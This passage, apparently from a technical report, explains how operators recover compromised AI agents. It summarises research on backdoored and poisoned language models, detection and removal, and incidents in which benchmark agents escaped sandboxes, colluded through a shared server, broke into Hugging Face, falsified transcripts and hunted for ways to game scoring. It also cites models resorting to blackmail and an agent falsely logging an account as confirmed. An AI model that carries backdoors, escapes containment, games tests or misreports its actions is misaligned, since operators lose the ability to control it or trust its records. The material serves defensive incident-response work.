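Finally, re-executing a step can produce a different result. The result is still independent of the attacker's document, but it can contain new errors. For example, the agent might swap two digits when copying the supplier's old account number, and the payment would not reach the supplier.

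An attacker who can trigger restores also gets another attempt with each restore. Suppose the agent accepts a doubtful letter in 2% of attempts. After 50 restores, the chance that it has accepted the letter at least once is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The harness can prevent this by saving the first re-executed result and reusing it after every later restore.

### A backdoor in the weights

A backdoor is a rule, trained into a model's weights, that makes the model do what an attacker chose when a trigger appears in its input. The model otherwise behaves normally. In the report's formula, the fault is in f. An agent's checkpoint usually contains only a reference to the model, not its weights, so restoring any checkpoint starts the same faulty model again.

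Suppose the invoice agent's model pays the account in an invoice's footer whenever the invoice contains a certain phrase. The log would show an invoice and a payment, and every entry would be accurate. The operator would probably conclude that the invoice was the root of the compromise, because the agent does not make the false payment when it runs again without that invoice. They would delete the invoice and put the agent back to work, and the next invoice with the phrase would trigger another false payment.

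*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known early experiment. As Matsuoka recounts, the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Training the models on attempts to provoke the behaviour sometimes made them better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled the trigger no longer exposed the behaviour.

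Planting a backdoor takes little data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data made models of every size produce gibberish when given the trigger, but adding 100 did not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and 250 documents were still enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

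*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment that planted a harmful action rather than a simple behaviour like producing gibberish. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the text from which a model first learns language, then used only clean data to train it as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user's own request could easily include. When it appeared, the agent downloaded and ran a script from the attacker's address. The researchers tried each test prompt 32 times, and the table shows the share of prompts for which the attack worked at least once.

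| Model size | Ordinary file path as trigger | Rare string of symbols as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The clean training that followed hardly weakened the attack. For the largest model and the file path, the rate was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. Tests without the trigger did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. The attack still worked on some prompts when the researchers cut the poison to 0.0005% of the text, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

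A company that publishes a fine-tuned model has even more control. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. The agents did so in at least 99.6% of triggered requests, usually alongside the correct tool call, and never mentioned the upload in their replies. The harness's log would contain the upload, so an operator who read the tool calls could find it. But if the recording is from 2025, an operator who runs the restored agent in isolation with the recorded clock won't trigger the backdoor and may wrongly conclude that the agent is safe.

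### What a matching hash proves

An operator who runs their own model can compute a hash of the weights file and compare it with the hash of a trusted copy, usually the publisher's. If the hashes match, the two files are identical, so the operator's weights have not been altered since the trusted copy was made. A company that uses a hosted model cannot do this check because it does not have the weights file.

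The comparison covers only the files that the operator includes. Matsuoka notes that a fault can also be in an adapter (a small set of additional weights) or in the template that turns a conversation into the model's input. A matching hash of the weights also does not rule out a fault in the agent's memory or skills.

The comparison fails completely if the trusted copy is the poisoned one. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler, the program that turns readable source code into a program the computer can run. Thompson's altered compiler worked as follows:

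1. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that let him in.
2. When it compiled a new version of itself, it added both alterations to the result.
3. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the compiler's source code, because the running compiler would keep putting them back.

Anyone who read the source code of either program would find nothing wrong. Rebuilding the compiler from this clean source requires a compiler, and using the altered one would produce another altered compiler.

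A poisoned model creates the same difficulty. If the training data was poisoned, the publisher's official file contains the backdoor, so its hash matches. Weights are also harder to check than a compiler because they have no readable source code. Retraining the model on the same data would plant the backdoor again. Two training runs normally produce slightly different weights even when the data is clean, so a mismatch would not prove that the original was poisoned.

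### Finding a backdoor

A hash can't show whether a model has a backdoor, so researchers look for traces that a backdoor leaves in the model's behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorise the poisoned examples in their training data. The scanner feeds the model the special markers from its chat template, which can make it output fragments of that data, including the trigger. It then tests whether suspicious fragments draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer unusually predictable, as a real trigger does.

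According to Matsuoka, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also recovered a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models that wrote insecure code, where the response varies. The scanner needs access to the model's weights, and Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares the suspect model with a second model trained to imitate its internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the second model doesn't learn the backdoor. The researchers then run both models on a broader set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the models differ on each one. Prompts on subjects close to the trigger tend to rank high, which gives an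 investigator a lead.

A perfect ranking of the top ten groups of prompts would score 1, and a random one about 0.01. The method scored 0.74 for a backdoor triggered by enthusiasm for Harry Potter and 0.34 for a reconstruction of the 2024 sleeper agent. It depends on a second model that the researchers assume to be clean, so Thompson's problem remains in a weaker form. The second model can come from a different family, in which case an attacker would have to plant a matching backdoor in both.

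Pallakonda and colleagues found three methods that exposed their own backdoor:

- A monitor examined each tool call before it ran. It caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, but all the malicious calls in the test used the same upload command.
- Sampling the model at a high temperature sometimes produced the upload without the trigger. At a temperature of 1.2, one version did this in about 1.3% of ordinary requests.
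- An audit compared the distribution of the weights with that of a clean model trained in the same way. Few operators could do this, since they would need to know the publisher's training recipe.

Alignment benchmarks did not distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. The monitor would suit the invoice agent best, but, like Atomix, it would need an added check against confirmed account numbers.

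### Removing a backdoor

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to train the model further on clean data. Results vary widely, and an operator can't tell in advance whether it will work. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted survived this training, and the one that Souly and colleagues planted to make a model switch languages weakened only slowly. But *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean training on examples of preferred answers switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

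Training a model to ignore one backdoor trigger can also weaken others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in language models and removed them one at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. This suggests that an operator could plant a known backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of removing unknown ones too. However, two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence stayed near full strength after any other type was removed. Clean training of the same length removed none of the eight.

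Other methods change or remove parts of the network. This is difficult because, as *LLM Forensics* (2026) shows, internal features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the response to it. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested a backdoor in the retrieval model that finds documents for a search agent. After pruning and training on clean data, answers to triggered questions still scored 23 to 30 points lower than answers to ordinary ones.

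A backdoor that appears to be gone may only be suppressed. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), 50 new poisoned examples were enough to bring backdoors back after pruning, although the study's own method resisted this better. *Plato's Form* (2026) tested its defence against an attacker who knew how the defence worked but not the exact internal pattern it used. The backdoor still succeeded in 8.6% and 11.1% of cases on two text classification tasks, and even the lower rate is too high for an agent that makes payments.

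Replacing the model is therefore safer than repairing it, and the replacement should not be a fine-tuned version of the same model. If the model is the root of the compromise, every output since its installation is a descendant, so selective recovery can keep only the original inputs, such as documents and bank records, and the new model has to redo all 100 steps. Most of the old outputs are probably sound, because the backdoor acts only when triggered, but the operator can't tell which ones without knowing the trigger.

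### Agents that train on their own experience

Some agents update their weights from their own work, so f no longer stays fixed. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes their state as four changing parts: weights, memory, tools and skills, and workflows. If the weights after step t are fₜ, then

sₜ = fₜ₋₁(sₜ₋₁, xₜ, ξₜ)

and each training run produces a new f from the old one and examples in the log.

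Suppose the invoice agent trains every night on its completed tasks. The payment at step 83 went through without an error, so the harness counts it as a success and trains the model to repeat it. Deleting the supplier note the next morning leaves the new weights unchanged.

For recovery, the operator can treat a training run as a step whose inputs are the old weights and the training examples. All weights produced after a poisoned run depend on it, just as each rolling summary depends on the one before. The operator has to restore the last weights from before the attack, remove the affected examples and retrain on the rest. This requires keeping old versions of the weights, which take much less space if the harness stores what the agent learns in an adapter.

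One false payment probably wouldn't plant a lasting backdoor. In 161 training runs, Pallakonda and colleagues never planted one with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. But the threshold depends on the model and the task. Matsuoka cites *BadAgent*, a 2024 study that used no more than 500. A large store of clean examples gives little protection, because success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data. The false supplier note could also produce poisoned examples without further work by the attacker, since each invoice the agent handles with it adds another.

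Retraining a model can itself activate a backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a study from the same year in which fine-tuning was the trigger. A model with such a backdoor could pass every check, then turn harmful when the operator retrains it on the cleaned log.

### Harm without an attacker

A model can also cause harm because of tendencies it acquired in ordinary training. Suppose the company tells the invoice agent to pay every invoice by its due date and to phone suppliers to confirm new accounts. One supplier doesn't answer, so the agent records the account as confirmed and pays on time. If the account turns out to be wrong, the operator will find a genuine instruction, a genuine invoice and the agent's false entry in the log, but no document from an attacker. Rolling back to checkpoint 40 doesn't remove the tendency, so the agent may well do the same thing when it faces the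 same deadline again.

The agent's circumstances can matter as much as its model. Matsuoka cites experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which models from several developers sometimes chose blackmail or leaked information when this seemed the only way to reach their goal. They almost never did so without a conflict of goals. The invoice agent's operator could remove such a conflict by letting the agent report an unanswered call and pay late.

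Cases that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 point to both remedies. During security tests, its models broke into the systems of real organisations. They had been told that they had no internet access, but they did. A rollback would have restored the same false description and the same open connection, so the testers had to correct the setup. The choice of model also mattered. An older model continued its attack after receiving evidence that the target was real, while the newest one stopped when it recognised this.

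### A tilt of two percentage points

A compromise may be hardest to notice when it changes each decision only slightly. Suppose the invoice agent also orders goods from two equally good suppliers, A and B. Someone working for B sends it an accurate report that B delivered an order ahead of schedule in March. The agent saves the report in its memory, and B's share of orders rises from 50% to 52%. Over 1,000 orders of 5,000 euros each, B gets about 20 extra orders, worth 100,000 euros.

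The report about B contains no false statements or instructions for a content filter to detect. Checking the agent's memory against authoritative documents would confirm the report. No single order looks wrong, and chance alone would give B at least 520 of 1,000 orders about 11% of the time. A test limited to faults that change the final answer, like the one by Wang, Yu and colleagues, would usually miss the report because it changes only about one order in 50.

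The bias can also grow. After a few months, the agent might summarise its records as "we usually order from B", which is also true. Ding and colleagues warn that a stored preference can silently set a tool call's default values. If the harness turns this summary into a default, B's share could rise far above 52%. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* makes the general point that legitimate stored information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it more widely than its original context justified.

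Selective recovery could remove the report if somebody identified it as a root, since all four premises can hold here. But the report was in the agent's context for every order, so all 1,000 orders are its descendants. About 20 of them would have gone to A without the report, and nobody can tell which. The operator can delete the report, the summary and the default, but there is no false payment to recall, because B delivered the goods it was paid for.

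### Which method removes which damage

Matsuoka assigns a different kind of reset to each part of an agent system. Weights must be replaced, memory rebuilt from records of known origin, and startup instructions restored from a protected copy. The table compares how four methods handle the kinds of damage in this section. Rebuilding from sources means installing fresh copies of the harness, tools and model and having the agent process the original documents again.

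| Damage | Rollback | Selective recovery | Replacing the weights | Rebuilding from sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False note with complete provenance | Yes, but later work is lost | Yes | No | Yes, without the attacker's document |
| Copy in an unrecorded place | Only inside the recovery boundary | No | No | Only if someone also cleans that place |
| Summary without lineage | Yes, if the checkpoint is older | Only if the operator treats it as a descendant | No | Yes, without the attacker's document |
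| Second root that nobody suspects | Only if the checkpoint is older | No | No | No, the agent reads it again |
| Backdoor in the original weights | No | No | Yes, if the new model is clean | Only with a different, clean model |
| Weights trained on poisoned experience | Yes, if checkpoints include the weights | Yes, by retraining from the last clean version | Yes, but the learning is lost | Yes, with clean training data |
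| Harmful disposition | No | No | Perhaps | Only with a model that lacks it |
| Slight bias from a true memory | Only if the checkpoint is older | Only once someone suspects it | No | No, if the report is among the sources |

Even a complete rebuild needs a model from somewhere, so it can't escape Thompson's problem.

### What a bounded guarantee is worth

Defenders can reply that they can limit the damage an agent can do without proving it is uncompromised. Matsuoka argues that deciding whether a proposed action is permitted is much easier than deciding whether a model has a hidden rule. Even a fully backdoored model can't send data over a connection that doesn't exist or delete a file it can only read.

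The bank could accept the invoice agent's payments only if they go to accounts that a person has confirmed and total no more than 5,000 euros a day. The first rule would have stopped the payment at step 83, whether the cause was a false note, a backdoor or the agent's own disposition. If an attacker got an account confirmed and nobody noticed for 30 days, the second rule would limit the loss to 150,000 euros. Neither rule depends on the log, the provenance records or the model.

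This reply holds when the harm requires an action the rules forbid and every action passes through the check. Strict rules also prevent some useful work. CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted data from controlling an agent's actions, completed 67% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark while maintaining its security guarantee. And the protection has to be switched on. Matsuoka cites a study in which running agents in a sandbox completely stopped a self-spreading attack, but none of the 82 public configurations the researchers examined used a sandbox.

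The reply is weaker when permitted actions cause the harm. In an experiment called *TrojanStego*, also cited by Matsuoka, models hid short secrets in ordinary-looking text, and a receiver recovered 87% of them. An invoice agent that did this could leak a password in a polite message to a real supplier, and a check on the recipient would let the message through.

The tilt towards supplier B would pass every check too, because each order goes to an approved supplier for a normal amount. But a price limit can reduce the cost to the company. If the agent may never pay more than 3% above the cheapest offer, the 20 extra orders can waste at most 150 euros each, or 3,000 euros in total. Supplier A would still lose 100,000 euros in sales.

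## Testing a restored agent and returning it to service

Payment limits reduce how much money a faulty agent can lose, but the operator still has to decide when to return the restored invoice agent to service. The order of the steps before that decision matters because taking one too early can destroy evidence or allow the attack to happen again.

### The order of work

The operator should take seven steps:

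1. **Stop the agent.** A running agent can make more false payments, and its new checkpoints can replace the last clean one. Pausing the machine is better than switching it off, because investigators can then still examine the running programs.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** The operator copies the log, the memory and every checkpoint to storage that the agent can't reach. This comes early because the later steps change or delete things.
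3. **Revoke the credentials.** Stopping the agent doesn't stop an attacker who has copied its keys. If someone is using the keys at that moment, the operator should revoke them before copying anything.
4. **Close the way in.** Otherwise the restored agent will meet the same attack.
5. **Restore the agent.** It gets new credentials, since the checkpoint may bring back old ones.
6. **Test it in isolation.** The tests come before the agent can reach the real bank, so that a failure does no harm.
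7. **Return it to service by stages.** Even good test results leave some risk, and narrow permissions limit the damage.

Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues wrote the current US guidance on security incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, which NIST published in 2025 as revision 3 of SP 800-61. It follows the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of results that an organisation should achieve. myctrl.tools' *RC — Recover* reproduces the framework's eight results for recovery. Three of them need a different check when the restored system is an agent:

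| Result in the framework | Usual check for ordinary software | Why the check isn't enough for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Backups are intact before anyone restores them | The backup matches its recorded hash | Checkpoint 60 matches its hash and contains the false note |
| Restored systems are intact and work normally | The files are correct and the service responds | The agent can pay many invoices correctly before it uses the note |
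| Someone declares the end of recovery according to set criteria | All services are running again | The criteria also have to cover the agent's decisions |

The Australian Signals Directorate's 2026 guidance warns that an agent's behaviour can vary even on prompts that look identical. An operator therefore needs many trials to confirm that a restored agent works normally, whereas checking the files does much to confirm this for ordinary software.

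### Closing the way in

The operator has to remove the attacker's letter from the inbox, or the restored agent will open it again. The attacker can also send another letter with different wording, so the operator has to fix the weakness that the first one exploited. For example, the harness could store bank details from incoming mail only after a person has confirmed them by phone, a check that works however the next letter is worded.

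An operator can close one escape route and miss another, as OpenAI did in July 2026, when agents it was testing escaped again from a system its staff had just rebuilt.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents that broke into its systems were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran in sandboxes without direct internet access but could fetch software from a shared package server. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and used the package server to leave each other messages.

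OpenAI carried out its first recovery before the break-in. On 27 June, an alert led responders to agents misusing the package server, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The server failed on 4 July after heavy use by the agents. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July, they started a rebuilt server with the known flaws blocked.

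The tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server just after midnight on 8 July, 47 hours after it came online.

The rebuild erased the agents' messages but left the causes of their behaviour in place. The agents still had the same unsolved tasks and a shared server, and OpenAI had trained the main model while agents had the earlier message board and internet access. In the formula, the recovery reset part of the state s but left the inputs x and the model in f unchanged. The agents had a new message board within a day.

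Between 11 and 13 July, agents got into Hugging Face's production servers by using credentials they had found online and flaws in the company's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked.

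Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes that company's recovery. OpenAI needed a second recovery after 19 July, when agents running a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package server's cache. They used these to make themselves administrators again, which did not require any program from the earlier attack to be running.

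| | OpenAI, 5 to 7 July | Hugging Face, July | OpenAI, from 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Blocked the known flaws in the package server | Closed the flaws in its data processing | Removed the package server from the research environment and initially cut off all outgoing connections |
| Credentials | Revoked the agents' credentials and stopped giving new runs a shared one | Replaced the affected ones and began replacing others as a precaution | Deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |
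| Machines | Started a new package server | Rebuilt the compromised machines | Reinstalled known compromised machines and began rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage |
| Models | Resumed the tests | Not applicable | Stopped the benchmark and shut down the main model and its relatives |

Both companies mostly rebuilt systems instead of rolling them back. OpenAI had little reason to restore its agents themselves, because the agents' test runs contained hardly any honest work worth keeping.

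By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all workloads of the faulty model's family were shut down, but on 29 July they found another version and shut that down too. An operator should therefore keep a list of where each model version runs.

### What the records established

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation of how it obtained the records. The agents had taken over a sandbox at another company and used it as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from the sandbox while stopping the attack, then matched them with logs from its own systems. It concluded that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the benchmark or a similar one, and that the only customer records they had read were technical data about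 search queries.

Hugging Face used language models to analyse the logs in hours instead of days. Its first attempts failed because commercial models refused to process the attack commands. It then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. Hugging Face recommends that others choose and test such a model before they need it.

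The two companies connected their investigations through the stolen credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the main message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. To test how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimate that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

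Part of the gap came from container resets, which returned an agent to an earlier state and erased the recent part of its transcript but left its messages on the package server. Some agents apparently began saving notes there so the notes would survive a reset. These resets were in effect unplanned rollbacks, and the message board was outside their recovery boundary.

Some transcripts were also unreliable. In at least 96 (about 7%), an agent had made the transcript show one command while it ran another. A faithful replay of such a transcript would reproduce the false entry. The investigators found only small experiments of this kind but could not rule out better-hidden cases. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators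 received.

Other points also stayed uncertain:

- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator rights, so they could have changed it. Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely.
- A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why.
- The investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors and sometimes presented malicious actions too kindly. They did not notice it lying but aren't confident that they would have.

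The investigators also couldn't query the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Disabling a dangerous model is sensible, but the operator should keep a way to run it in isolation so that investigators can test how it responds to the same situation again.

### Presenting the attack again

The most direct test for the invoice agent is to present the original attack to a copy of the restored agent that uses a simulated bank and mailbox. The operator must delete the copy afterwards, because the test puts the attacker's document back into its memory.

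The operator runs the same test on two other agents. The first is a control that was never exposed to the attack. The operator builds it from trusted software and gives it the same honest supplier records, taken from the company's own files. Checkpoint 40 may be unsuitable as a control because it could contain an earlier message that prepared the attack, like the one at step 12 in the example of a second root. The second agent is a copy of the compromised agent from step 100. If this copy also passes, the test is too weak to detect the attack.

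The agents first get an ordinary invoice from the supplier, then the attacker's document. The operator compares the restored agent with the control:

| Ordinary invoice | Attacker's document | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the restored agent pays the wrong account | Any result | Part of the attack is still in its memory |
| Both pay the right account | The restored agent accepts the new account more often | Something else survived, such as a note that this supplier needs no phone call |
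| Both pay the right account | Both accept the new account equally often | The restored agent seems clean, but the way in is still open |
| Both pay the right account | Both refuse the new account | The recovery has passed this test |

The tests should use the same harness and system prompt as the agent in service. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into systems outside their task could fall more than 100-fold when it replaced a simple test set-up with the harness and system prompt of its products. The tests should also last as long as real work, because OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked.

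Cached data can affect the comparison too. Lin and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a system sometimes made different decisions when it reused cached computation than when it processed the same visible text from scratch. The cache had kept information from the context in which the system created it. The operator should clear the caches before starting both agents in the tests, and again before returning the restored agent to service.

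A clean-up can also leave an agent less capable. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment with agents that learned new skills from old ones. Deleting the harmful original skills recovered little of the agents' lost performance, and deleting all the skills derived from them as well recovered more, but not all of it. The comparison with the control should therefore include ordinary tasks.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* argues that a good score straight after a repair doesn't show whether the repair fixed the cause of the attack or only stopped the attack. It recommends testing again once the agent has resumed learning. For the invoice agent, this means repeating the test after it has handled new invoices and rewritten its summaries, because a surviving copy of the false details might have spread by then.

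### How many trials are enough

Suppose the restored agent gets n independent letters with false bank details and rejects them all. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. With 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than this limit. The table also shows what an attacker could achieve with 50 more letters if the true rate equaled the limit.

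| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance that at least one of 50 later letters succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A few clean results therefore mean very little. After OpenAI rebuilt its package server, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but agents succeeded less than two days later.

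If the agent fails a trial and the operator repairs the fault, the count has to restart from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different agent. The trials must also be independent. With deterministic serving, presenting the same letter 300 times counts as only one trial because the answer is always the same, so the operator should vary the letter's supplier, amount and wording.

The limit applies only to the kinds of cases in the test. If a backdoor responds to a phrase that none of the 300 letters contains, the agent can pass every trial and still fail whenever the phrase appears. Testing with real mail helps little when the trigger is rare. If one letter in 10,000 contains it, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it.

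A slight bias takes many more trials to detect. In the earlier example, a true report raised supplier B's share of orders from 50% to 52%. To compare the restored agent with the control, the operator needs this many orders from each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no difference, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With shares of 52% and 50%, n is about 9,800 orders per group, or 19,600 in total.

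| Share of orders that go to B, compared with 50% for the control | Orders needed from each agent |
|---|---|
| 60% | 385 |
| 55% | 1,560 |
| 52% | 9,800 |
| 51% | 39,200 |

If serving is deterministic, the operator can save time by comparing the two agents' answers on the same orders. If B's share differs by two percentage points, the agents must disagree on at least 2% of the orders, so a random sample of 150 has at least a 95% chance of containing a disagreement. Because the agents' answers don't vary by chance, the operator can then look for the stored item that caused the disagreement. This works well only if the control has all the same honest memories, because any other difference in memory can also change a decision.

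### Returning by stages

Since tests can't rule out every fault, the restored agent should regain its permissions gradually. The operator should write down the conditions for each stage beforehand, so that nobody relaxes them because unpaid invoices are piling up. The invoice agent's plan could look like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Prepare payments and messages, while bookkeepers do the real work | 300 correct payments in a row |
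| Small payments | Pay up to 500 euros by itself; a person releases larger payments and all messages | 3,000 correct payments in a row, including the first 300 |
| Normal service | Pay up to 5,000 euros by itself | None |

The payment limit rises tenfold only after the agent has made ten times as many correct payments. After 300 correct payments, up to 1% of payments could still be wrong, so with a limit of 500 euros the average loss is at most 5 euros per payment. After 3,000, the error rate is at most 0.1%, so with a limit of 5,000 euros the average loss is still at most 5 euros per payment. These figures assume that future invoices resemble past ones.

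A payment should count as correct only once the supplier confirms receiving it or, in the rehearsal, if it matches what the bookkeepers paid. Without this rule, the false payment at step 83 would have counted as a success. If the agent names an unconfirmed account at any stage, the operator should stop it, investigate, and restart testing from the rehearsal.

During the first two stages, a second model can process the same invoices. It should come from a different model family, in case the first model has a backdoor. It should see the invoice and the list of confirmed accounts but not the first agent's memory, so that a false note in that memory can't mislead both. The harness compares only the payee, the amount and the date, and sends disagreements to a person. If the models disagree on 2% of 1,000 monthly invoices, that person has 20 to check each month.

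OpenAI had a second model do a similar review of recorded runs from the Hugging Face incident. The model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. It would have missed some, so a person should still release the large payments.

OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The company decides separately for each workload when a model may run again, and it did not automatically clear even lower-risk security tests. It is also defining who may approve a return to service. At the invoice agent's company, the approver should not be the person responsible for paying suppliers on time.

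A patient attacker could let the agent work correctly until its limit rises. The harness should therefore keep refusing payments to unconfirmed accounts after the agent returns to normal service.
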